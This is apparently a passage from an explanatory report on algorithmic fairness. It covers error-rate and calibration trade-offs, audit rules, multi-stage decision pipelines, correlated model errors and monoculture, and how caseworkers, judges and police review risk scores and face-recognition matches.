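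In a hypothetical office, every claimant's true chance of being ineligible is either 10% or 60%, and the office flags everyone at 60%. Group A has 500 people at each level. Group B has 800 people at 10% and 200 at 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 35% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 31% (200 of 650) | 10% (80 of 800) |
| False negative rate | 14% (50 of 350) | 40% (80 of 200) |
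| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |

The pattern is similar to that of COMPAS, even though the office has treated people with the same risk alike. To raise group B's false positive rate to 31%, the office would have to flag about 185 people from group B whose risk is only 10%. To lower group A's rate to 10%, it would have to leave unflagged about 340 people from group A whose risk is 60%, while flagging everyone in group B with that risk.

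A group's false positive rate can fall because of changes that harm the group. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start charging Black people with minor drug offences. Most of the new defendants are low risk, so courts release them. Adding 1,000 people with a 10% risk to group A would lower its false positive rate from 31% to 13%, even though the system would flag exactly the same people as before. Making predictions less accurate can also lower the rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the risk estimates for Black defendants in the Broward County data until their false positive rate matched that of white defendants. The blurred estimates ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender only 57% of the time, down from 76% and close to the 50% expected from guessing.

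The same paper argues that predictive parity and calibration are weak guarantees too. A bank could score applicants only by the default rate in their neighbourhood. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank would still refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends using error rates to assess fairness. She argues that predictive parity concerns how much a judge should believe a score, while fairness mostly concerns how the judge treats people. She therefore looks at how a system balances false positives against false negatives for each group. COMPAS's false positive rate was 1.6 times its false negative rate for Black defendants, but half its false negative rate for white defendants. This resembles a court that requires proof beyond reasonable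 doubt to convict white defendants but only a likelihood of guilt to convict Black defendants, which would clearly be discriminatory.

Hellman accepts that a difference in error ratios between groups does not prove that a system applies different standards to them, because groups with different base rates will have different ratios even under the same standard. She treats the gap as a reason to investigate where the base rates come from. The data may be wrong, for example if police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct. The data may also be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice. If people who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that uses this fact against them adds to the harm the abuse did.

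The law professor Aziz Huq proposes asking more broadly whether a policy does a minority group more good than harm, counting members who might otherwise become victims of crime. Hellman replies that benefits to others in the group cannot make up for unfairness to the people scored. If an exam gives well-prepared men low grades, other men may face less competition for jobs, but the exam is no fairer to the men who took it.

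Corbett-Davies and Goel are right that an auditor cannot infer discrimination from an error gap alone, and they too worry about biased arrest data. They disagree with Hellman mostly about what to do once the data seem accurate. They would then apply one threshold to everyone, while Hellman would still hesitate if the difference in base rates came from past injustice.

There is also a practical remedy that both sides could accept, which is to predict better. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, explains why a model can be harder on the good risks in a disadvantaged group even when it never sees who belongs to it. When a model has little information, it pulls each person's score towards the average for people with similar records, and in a poorer group that average is lower. In a simple version of her model, the expected score of a person with true ability to repay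 $a$, in a group with average $\mu$, is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mu + \gamma\,a,$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of the variation in ability that the data capture. Take two people with an ability of 70, one from a group that averages 60 and one from a group that averages 40. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 for both groups, their expected scores are 65 and 55. If the lender collects better data on the poorer group and raises its $\gamma$ to 0.8, the second person's expected score rises to 64. The lender has nearly closed the gap without lowering its standards for anyone, although it has to pay for the data.

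### Equal rates, unequal harm

Even if a benefit office achieved equal error rates, it could still do more harm to one group than to another. Chouldechova considers a court that gives every flagged defendant a long sentence, $t_{\max}$, and everyone else a short one, $t_{\min}$. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the average Black and white sentences is then

$$(t_{\max}-t_{\min})\,(FPR_b - FPR_w).$$

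Equal false positive rates make this zero, but only because the court imposes the same penalty on both groups and the formula assumes that a month in jail hurts everyone equally. When the harm of a wrong flag differs, each group's rate has to be multiplied by its own harm. How often the office checks people matters as well:

$$\text{harm per eligible person} = \text{checks per year} \times FPR \times \text{harm per wrong flag}.$$

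In the earlier example, a wrongful suspension does 4 units of harm to a poor household and 1 to a household on the median income. With one check a year and a false positive rate of 5% for both, the average eligible poor household suffers 0.2 units of harm a year and the average median-income household 0.05. If the office checks poor households four times a year because their earnings are irregular, their average rises to 0.8, sixteen times the median-income figure, though an audit of error rates would still find no gap.

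Equalising harm would require a much lower false positive rate for poor households, and so more missed overpayments among them. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different harms can justify different thresholds, and give the hypothetical example that detaining Black defendants does more social damage than detaining white ones. However, the cost formula is meant to minimise total harm, which would not generally make harm equal, and a group with a high base rate could still bear more of it.

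Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of fairness reflect what the decision-maker wants, such as profit, rather than the interests of disadvantaged groups. He proposes that researchers instead measure how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between groups and within them. This approach is better but harder to carry out, because an auditor needs to know what happened to people after the decision and what would have happened without it.

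### What the rules ask auditors to measure

Current law requires neither equal error rates nor equal harm. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools without an independent bias audit from the past year. The auditor computes the selection rate, the share of applicants the tool selects, for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest one to get an "impact ratio". The employer must publish the results, but the law sets no pass mark.

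People often judge ratios of selection rates by the "four-fifths rule", which treats anything below 80% as a warning sign. If an employer selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, the ratio is 74%. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that this was only ever a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines, and that it ignores sample size. A firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women has the same ratio as one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, but hiring one more woman in place of a man would reverse the ratio at the second firm.

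Selection rates also don't measure errors. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and the tool selects 20 from each. In one group it picks only qualified people, and in the other it picks at random. The impact ratio is 100%, but the tool rejects 60% of qualified applicants in the first group and 80% in the second. The city's choice of measure is understandable, since an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

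Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, to be appropriately accurate. Their makers must state the accuracy levels and the metrics used. Under Article 13, they must also state performance for specific groups "when appropriate". Neither article requires makers to report false positive and false negative rates, or requires those rates to be equal across groups.

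According to Ragnedda and Ruiu's *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (2026), New York's audit requirement was still in place in August 2026. The European duties for high-risk systems were due to start that month, but a political agreement postponed them while officials finish the standards and guidance.

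## How does an error at one stage change what happens at the next?

Audits under New York's hiring law cover one tool at a time, but someone who applies for a job, a loan or a benefit usually goes through several checks. The error rates of the whole process can be much lower or much higher than those of any single check, depending on how the organisation combines the checks and how often different checks make the same mistakes.

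### Two flags, or any one of five

Suppose the imaginary benefit office runs two models and suspends a payment only if both flag the claim. Each model catches 80% of ineligible claimants and wrongly flags 10% of eligible ones. Suppose too that the models' mistakes are independent within each group, so a mistake by one model makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. The office then suspends payments to 64% of ineligible claimants (0.8 × 0.8) and 1% of eligible ones (0.1 × 0.1).

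If 200 of its 10,000 claimants are ineligible, the office makes 128 correct suspensions and 98 wrong ones using both models, so 57% are right. With one model it would make 160 correct suspensions and 980 wrong ones, so only 14% would be right. However, adding the second model increases the number of ineligible claimants the office misses from 40 to 72. Each flag multiplies the odds that a claimant is ineligible by 0.8/0.1, or 8, so the odds rise from 1:49 to 8:49 after the first flag and 64:49 after the second.

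In many processes, a single failed check is enough for a refusal. Suppose a lender checks identity, address, income, employment and credit history, and each check wrongly fails 5% of sound applicants. Only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of sound applicants would pass all five, so the lender would refuse 23% of them. To bring that down to 5%, each check could wrongly fail only about 1% of sound applicants. Refusing after any failed check does catch more unsound applicants. Five checks that each catch 30% of them would together catch 83%.

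These figures all assume that the checks' mistakes are independent, which is unusual in practice. Two models that read the same income record will both go wrong if an employer has reported the income incorrectly. The table shows what happens if half or all of each check's mistakes come from a source that the checks share.

| | Independent mistakes | Half the mistakes shared | All mistakes shared |
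|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible claimants flagged by both models | 64% | 71% | 80% |
| Eligible claimants flagged by both models | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| Sound applicants who fail at least one of five checks | 23% | 14% | 5% |

For the benefit office, shared mistakes remove most of the protection the second model was supposed to give. With half the mistakes shared, the second flag multiplies the odds that a suspension is right by about 1.7 instead of 8, and only 22% of suspensions are right. For the lender, shared mistakes reduce the number of wrong refusals, because the same people wrongly fail several checks.

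Buying the two models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and finds that their errors correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. If two fraud models each had a 10% false positive rate and their errors had a correlation of 0.75, nearly 8% of eligible claimants would be flagged by both. This is only an illustration, because forecasting is a different task and some answers had probably leaked into the models' training data.

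*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When some of the models graded others, they overrated models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. A model that reviews another model's flags could have the same weakness. A human reviewer adds the full protection of a second stage only if their mistakes are independent of the model's.

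### Fair stages in an unfair process

Equal opportunity means that qualified people in every group have the same chance of being selected. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) shows that two stages can each meet this standard even when the two combined do not.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, and 50 in each group are able to do the work. A résumé filter selects 80% of the people with strong résumés in each group for interview and rejects everyone else. Interviewers then hire 75% of the able people they meet from each group. But able people in group B have had less help writing résumés, so fewer of them have strong ones.

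| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Able to do the job | 50 | 50 |
| Able, with a strong résumé | 40 | 20 |
| Able and interviewed | 32 | 16 |
| Able and hired | 24 | 12 |
| Share of able people hired | 48% | 24% |

An auditor who checked each stage separately would find 80% for both groups at the filter and 75% for both at the interviews. Yet an able person in group A is twice as likely to get a job as one in the other group. The filter satisfies equal opportunity for people with strong résumés, but the firm wants people who can do the work.

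Bower and colleagues prove that if the auditor judges the first stage by the final qualification, the ratios between the groups' pass rates multiply across the stages. In the example, the filter passes 64% of able people in group A and 32% in group B, a ratio of 2. The interviews have a ratio of 1, so the whole process has a ratio of 2. To calculate this, the auditor would need to know which of the people the filter rejected could have done the job, and firms seldom find out.

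In principle, a firm can correct an imbalance at either stage. Bower and colleagues imagine a firm that hires 2 people from 90 majority and 10 minority applicants. Tripling the minority applicants' chance of an interview, relative to the majority's, has the same effect on expected hires as tripling their relative chance of a job after the interview. But people rejected at the first stage can't be hired at the second. In the table, even if the interviewers hired all 16 able people they meet from group B, they would hire only 32% of the group's able applicants.

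A data preparation step can change who benefits from a model's predictions, even though people rarely think of it as a decision. Biswas and Rajan (2021) studied such steps in *Fair Preprocessing*. In one system built on the German loan dataset, a step that kept only the most informative variables changed the prediction from good credit to bad for 3.6% of men and 1.1% of women. This helped, because without the preparation steps the system rated men as good risks more often than women, by about 12 percentage points, and with them the gap almost disappeared.

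Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied cases where a person needs approval from only one of several organisations. Suppose two colleges each admit 75% of applicants from each of two groups. Everyone in the first group has a 75% chance at each college. In the second group, half the students are certain to get in and the other half have a 50% chance at each. If everyone applies to both colleges, 6.25% of the first group and 12.5% of the second get no place. If students instead needed two approvals, such as admission and financial aid, with the same chances for each, 62.5% of the second group would succeed, compared with 56.25% of the first.

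Dwork and Ilvento regard this college example as partly a technicality, since applying twice brings the students' chances closer together. Their online advertising example is more worrying. A shop outbids an employer for the attention of new mothers, so few of them see the employer's job advertisement. The employer notices that too few women see it and bids more for women in general, but the extra bids mostly reach women without young children. The figures for men and women now match, but still few new mothers see the advertisement. The employer may not be allowed to collect the data that would reveal the problem. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of individual components cannot show whether a system is fair.

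Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, show that two stages that each look fair can together be as unfair as possible, by the standard that similar people should have similar chances. Suppose a firm divides its applicants into teams and hires one team at random, so every applicant has the same chance of a job. A year later it promotes everyone it hired if they are one particular team, and nobody otherwise. Both steps look fair, because the firm treats all applicants alike when hiring and all team members alike when promoting. But an applicant on that particular team is certain of promotion once hired, while an equally good applicant on any other team has no chance.

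Ordinary company policies can have a milder version of this effect. In another example, each team of five shares a bonus pool of 100, and stronger members get more. Alice and Eve both have a qualification score of 0.8, and they get 35 each because they are on the same team. Frank also scores 0.8 but gets 57 because he is the only strong person on his team. George, who scores 0.6, gets 36, slightly more than Alice. A firm that puts its talented minority recruits together so that they can support one another could therefore lower their bonuses. Spreading them out would not always help, because some firms pay everyone on a team according to its average quality.

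A simple audit would miss all this, because similar applicants were equally likely to be hired and similar people on the same team got similar bonuses. Comparing the teams' average quality might not reveal it either, because a malicious firm could pair each minority recruit with a slightly stronger majority colleague, who would then nearly always win the promotion. An auditor has to compare similar people on different teams and follow them to the final result. Likewise, if a benefit office investigates the riskiest tenth of each day's claims, an auditor has to compare claims across days, since two identical claims can have different results if they arrive on different days.

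The second stage can avoid this problem by ignoring who else is on the team. If it doesn't, Dwork and colleagues recommend designing the first stage so that similar people have similar chances of ending up in each kind of team, for example by drawing teams partly at random. The firm can then change its bonus policy, within limits, without making the process unfair.

### A flag that stays on file

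Error rates usually describe a single decision, but an organisation can store a flag and reuse it. The Dutch tax authority kept a list of possible fraudsters, known as FSV, from November 2013 to February 2020, according to the data protection regulator's decision to fine it (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2022). An anonymous tip from an angry neighbour could be enough to put someone on the list, and nobody could get off it, according to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*.

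Much of the information on the Dutch tax authority's fraud blacklist was wrong, out of date or unrelated to fraud, and people on the list faced intense supervision, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection watchdog finds tax authority violated GDPR* (2021). The law firm Fieldfisher reports that the authority shared the data of about 270,000 people with other government bodies. The authority also used the list to build risk models and to decide whether to fine people who owed tax or had to repay benefits. It was fined a total of €3.7 million, including €750,000 for incorrect and obsolete information and €250,000 for keeping the data far too long, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*.

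People can mistake a stored flag for new evidence. In the first benefit office example, a flag was right 27% of the time. Suppose the office passes its flags to a tax agency, whose own model is just as accurate but reads the same income records and flags the same people. An official who believed that the two flags were independent would multiply the odds by 18 twice and conclude that a flagged person was 87% likely to be ineligible, when the true figure would still be 27%.

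Errors also add up on a list that nobody can leave, as they do across the lender's five checks. Suppose an office checks everyone once a year, wrongly flags 5% of eligible people each time and never removes a name. If each year's mistakes are independent, about 26% of eligible people will be on the list after six years. If the model makes the same mistakes every year, the share stays at 5%, but those people get a new flag each year that appears to confirm the old one.

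### When everyone uses the same model

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many organisations rely on the same or similar algorithms. Researchers mainly worry that the same people will then get the same bad result everywhere, which they call outcome homogenisation. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, give the example of three firms that each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates. If all three reject the same two, those two get no offers. If they all reject different people, everyone gets at least two offers. Each firm's error rate is 20% in both cases, so an audit of one firm could not show which case applied.

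Toups and colleagues tested commercial systems that recognise speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken commands, three systems failed on 22%, 26% and 47% of the recordings. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. The researchers found the same pattern in all eleven datasets. Their comparison does not account for some cases being harder than others, although the facial expressions that every system got wrong did not look especially hard to them. When a system improved, it was less likely to fix mistakes on cases that both rival systems also got wrong. Those cases made up 27% of its mistakes but only 10% of the mistakes it fixed.

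The largest study of real decisions, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that all used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for any application in the next 330 days, so one bad session can affect many applications. Among people who applied for four positions, pymetrics recommended 10% for none of them. It turned down about 42% of applications overall, so that share would have been about 3% if its decisions had been independent.

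The researchers also ran the vendor's models on about 940 applicants as if each had applied for everything. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of the 495 models. But when the researchers limited applicants to jobs similar to the ones they had chosen, an applicant needed 25 applications to cut the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

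For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, and found that rejections there were close to independent. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and able people would do better everywhere even if every employer used a different test. The data also cannot show whether the people pymetrics rejected would have done the jobs well, so the 10% is a rejection rate, not a false negative rate.

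Combining many employers' results can also hide differences between groups. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended Black applicants 90% as often as white applicants, above the four-fifths line. When the researchers tested each position separately, about 11% fell below the line by a statistically significant margin. New York's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data it has pooled from several employers.

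Hiring with language models could leave more applicants without any interview. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model the firm chose at random. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics exaggerate this problem. Firms have a certain number of jobs to fill, and once one firm hires the best candidate, the next hires the runner-up, even if both use the same ranking. A shared algorithm therefore changes who is out of work but not how many people are. Kim and colleagues let each of 30 firms hire one person. Applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the top candidates had many offers to choose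 from. But the firms were less likely to hire the best applicants.

This argument is convincing for jobs, but it depends on the number of places being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would find work when firms used different algorithms. Many of the decisions in earlier sections are closer to this fixed-score case. A lender that refuses everyone above a certain risk does not have to lend the money to the next person in line, and a fraud team has no reason to clear one claimant because it has flagged another. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of sound applicants, all five refuse about 3 in 10 million of those applicants when their errors are independent, and 5% when they use the same model.

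Even when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared bias can determine who misses out. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (*Monocultural Biases*, 2026) asked ten language models to choose between pairs of invented job applicants, testing each model before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of the increase came from the models agreeing more about who was better qualified, which an employer would want. But after post-training the models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones, although the researchers had varied only names and graduation years. Bone and colleagues want regulators to measure how closely different firms' decisions match, because a single firm would struggle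 to spot the pattern.

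## Do human reviewers catch the errors that a model passes to them?

Even a model with many false positives may do little harm if the caseworkers or judges who review its flags recognise the wrong ones. But reviewers who mostly agree with the model remove few of its errors, as would a second model that read the same records.

### Correcting, deferring and overriding for other reasons

A reviewer may correct a wrong score because something in the file or the conversation contradicts it. They may also accept the score despite such evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe two forms of it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to disregard a tool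 after seeing it make mistakes.

Reviewers can also override or accept scores for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as sympathy for young people. The override rate does not distinguish these overrides from real corrections. The imaginary benefit office's model flagged 670 claims, 490 of them wrongly. Three reviewers might treat the flagged claims as follows.

| Reviewer | Flags overridden | Wrong flags upheld | Right flags upheld |
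|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every flag | 0 | 490 | 180 |
| Overrides only the wrong flags | 490 | 0 | 180 |
| Overrides for unrelated reasons | 490 | 132 | 48 |

The last two reviewers both override 73% of flags, which is also the share of flags that were wrong before the review. One of them removes every false positive, but 73% of the flags the other upholds are still wrong.

To tell these reviewers apart, a researcher needs to know which flags were right. Otherwise, it helps to compare similar cases that received different scores or recommendations from the model. If officials treat those cases differently, the model's output is influencing them, though this doesn't show whether the influence is good. In *Bias in the Loop*, an article about American anti-fraud work, Ugale (2026) urges agencies to test how their examiners use risk scores as well as whether the scores are accurate. An office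 could test how examiners use the scores by having them review closed cases, some with deliberately wrong scores.

### A fault at a child-abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave wrong scores to people handling live reports of child abuse, which would have been unethical to do on purpose. Workers at the county's hotline decide which reports a social worker should investigate. Since August 2016 a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from the family's administrative records. The score combines predictions of whether the authorities will remove the child from home and whether someone will report the child again. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker who wants to drop the case needs a supervisor's approval.

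For a time, faulty database queries gave the model zeros in place of some true values, so some families' scores were too low and others too high. Most scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores with the correct data and compared them with the scores workers had seen. They studied 11,802 reports, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

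| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, and the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, and the correct score was the same or lower | about 30% |
| Displayed as mandatory, whether or not correctly | 66% |
| Displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

If workers had simply followed the tool, the first two rows would match. The extra investigations were also productive. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first row, compared with 15% in the second.

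Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Below the top scores, they treated cases with overstated scores much like correctly scored ones. At the top, they investigated 57% of the families that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with about 45% of all reports. Some of those families would probably have scored fairly high even without the error, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

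Among families who should have had the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Yet the share of such families investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. The label alone cannot have caused that rise if families who never received it were just as likely to be investigated. Workers may have learned to read the records more carefully, or something else may have changed the month the tool was introduced, although the researchers found no change in policy or in the kinds of reports coming in.

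De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers did well. They had heard the call and could look up the correct records themselves. They had learned the job before the tool existed, so people hired later might do worse. The tool also gave a score with no explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have led workers to think they didn't need to check the records.

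The study measures correctness against the score the tool should have displayed, which can itself be wrong about a child. It is therefore good evidence that people can make up for a data fault, but weaker evidence that they can spot the mistakes of a model that is working properly. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) addresses the second question more directly. It reports that hotline workers treated some cases as high risk that a model trained to predict removal did not. A worker might reasonably send someone to help a family with a history of substance abuse even if removal is unlikely. But the paper also warns that experts can agree because they share a bias, so their agreement does not prove the model wrong.

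### Judges with risk scores

In the early 2000s Virginia began giving risk scores to people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The sentencing guidelines recommended against jail or prison for anyone who scored below a cutoff, but judges made the final decision. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, who were otherwise much alike. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

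The recommendation clearly influenced judges, but they often departed from it. They diverted fewer than half of the defendants whom the guidelines recommended for diversion from jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac also compared changes in sentences for defendants who were and were not eligible for scoring. Among eligible defendants, judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, which left the overall incarceration rate unchanged. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

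Many of the overrides came from leniency toward young defendants and had little to do with spotting wrong predictions. The tool gave young people higher scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. After the tool arrived, young defendants' probability of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Many judges would call this leniency a proper use of their discretion, though an evaluator who cared only about predicting crime would count it as a mistake. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

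Overrides can also be unfair. Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in racial disparities across Virginia as a whole, though they could not rule out a moderate one in sentence lengths. Disparities grew, however, in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. At the hotline, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no sign that workers' readiness to follow the tool widened racial gaps.

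A judge may follow a recommendation without trusting it. The economist Alex Albright tested this idea in Kentucky, where courts have used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* Much later, the state added recommendations to the scores that judges were already getting. A recommendation of lenient bail increased lenient bail by 50%, even though it gave judges no new information for predicting misconduct. Albright argues that the recommendation protects judges from blame, because if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the official advice was to release.

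Something similar may have happened with sex offenders in Virginia. The state designed its risk score for them so that it could only justify longer sentences, but their sentences fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient. Many of the judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A recommendation to release can therefore correct an existing bias towards detention, which a recommendation to detain could reinforce.

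Albright also found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Because judges can choose whether to follow a lenient recommendation, the protection from blame it offers them will not help all defendants equally.

Whether reviewers correct an error may depend on its direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the guidelines' recommended sentence. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low and discount those that were mistakenly high. Hotline workers did the reverse, correcting mistakenly low scores more than mistakenly high ones. Perhaps reviewers mostly catch errors that go against what they already wanted to do, but two studies of such different jobs are not enough to establish this.

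### From a face match to an arrest

A face match is easier to check than a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because a detective can compare it with existing facts, such as the suspect's height, tattoos and whereabouts, often within days. Even so, police have arrested people whom a few simple checks would have cleared.

Facial recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns the faces that look most similar. If the culprit is not in the database, every face it returns is a false positive. Police policies commonly state that a match is only a lead and cannot justify an arrest. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describe two ways officers nevertheless turned a match into grounds for a warrant.

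In at least seven cases, police put the candidate's photograph in a lineup and a witness picked it out. This looks like independent confirmation, but the software had chosen the candidate for resembling the culprit, and the other people in the lineup often looked less like the culprit. Suppose that half of a system's candidates are guilty and that witnesses pick a guilty person 60% of the time. If they would pick an ordinary innocent person 10% of the time, a pick raises the chance of guilt from 50% to 86%. If they would pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, it raises the chance only to 60%. (These figures are invented.)

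In other cases, the only confirmation came from an officer who compared the two photographs and thought they looked alike. The officer was repeating the software's comparison while already knowing the result. This happened to Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma when someone defrauded banks in three Maryland counties. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in the first county that facial recognition had identified her, without saying who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first investigation. The single match now looked like two pieces of evidence, and it led to Williams spending six months in jail.

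Yu and Wessler list other evidence that police overlooked:

- Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, unlike the suspect.
- Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant.
- Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect.
- Police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for fingerprint and DNA results that would have pointed to someone else.
- At least four people, including Kimberlee Williams, lived far from the crime, and police appear not to have checked whether they could have been there.

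A judge or magistrate should provide another review before approving a warrant, but sees only what the officer includes in the application. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, used a face match and a lineup to obtain a warrant for Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the application left out the poor quality of the suspect's picture and a licence plate search that found no trace of Dillon's cars in the area. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), police also left out a restaurant employee's statement that the suspect was a regular customer.

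American courts have ruled differently in these cases. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against a detective. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He saw good reason to think that nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing. In Woodruff's case, where police also had a lineup identification, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled for the detective without a trial. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Angela Lipps, who spent six months in jail on a North Dakota warrant, filed a complaint much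 like Osorio's in September 2026.

Counts of such arrests differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) gives at least nine documented American cases as of March 2026, while the ACLU counted 15 people in June. The ACLU's published list of names omits Osorio and Jason Vernau, whom Miami police jailed for three days, according to the AI Incident Database. The ACLU separately mentions a North Carolina man who spent three months in jail. Together, these sources describe 17 people. In at least one British case, police arrested Alvi Choudhury in January 2026 for a burglary 100 miles from where he was at the time, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* (2026).

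Seventeen is a minimum, since a wrongly arrested person may never learn that police used the software. The list also doesn't show how often officers catch a false match, because when a detective notices that a candidate has the wrong tattoos and moves on, there is no arrest or lawsuit. To estimate how well officers review matches, a researcher would need a record of every search, including the candidates whom police rejected.

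Some places now require independent evidence. Under the settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit, Detroit officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo lineup. Indiana has a similar law. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions ban police from using face recognition.

### What a reviewer of flags never sees

Hotline workers could catch scores that were too low because they handled every call. A benefit officer who receives only flagged claims cannot do this, so even a perfect reviewer in the imaginary office would miss the 20 ineligible people whom the model did not flag.

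Ordinary reviewers also miss some cases that the first model caught, as a second model does. Suppose an officer clears 80% of the false flags but mistakenly clears 10% of the correct ones. The office then acts on 98 false flags and 162 correct ones, so the review raises the share of correct flags from 27% to 62%. But it also raises the number of ineligible claimants the office misses from 20 to 38, and the false negative rate from 10% to 19%.

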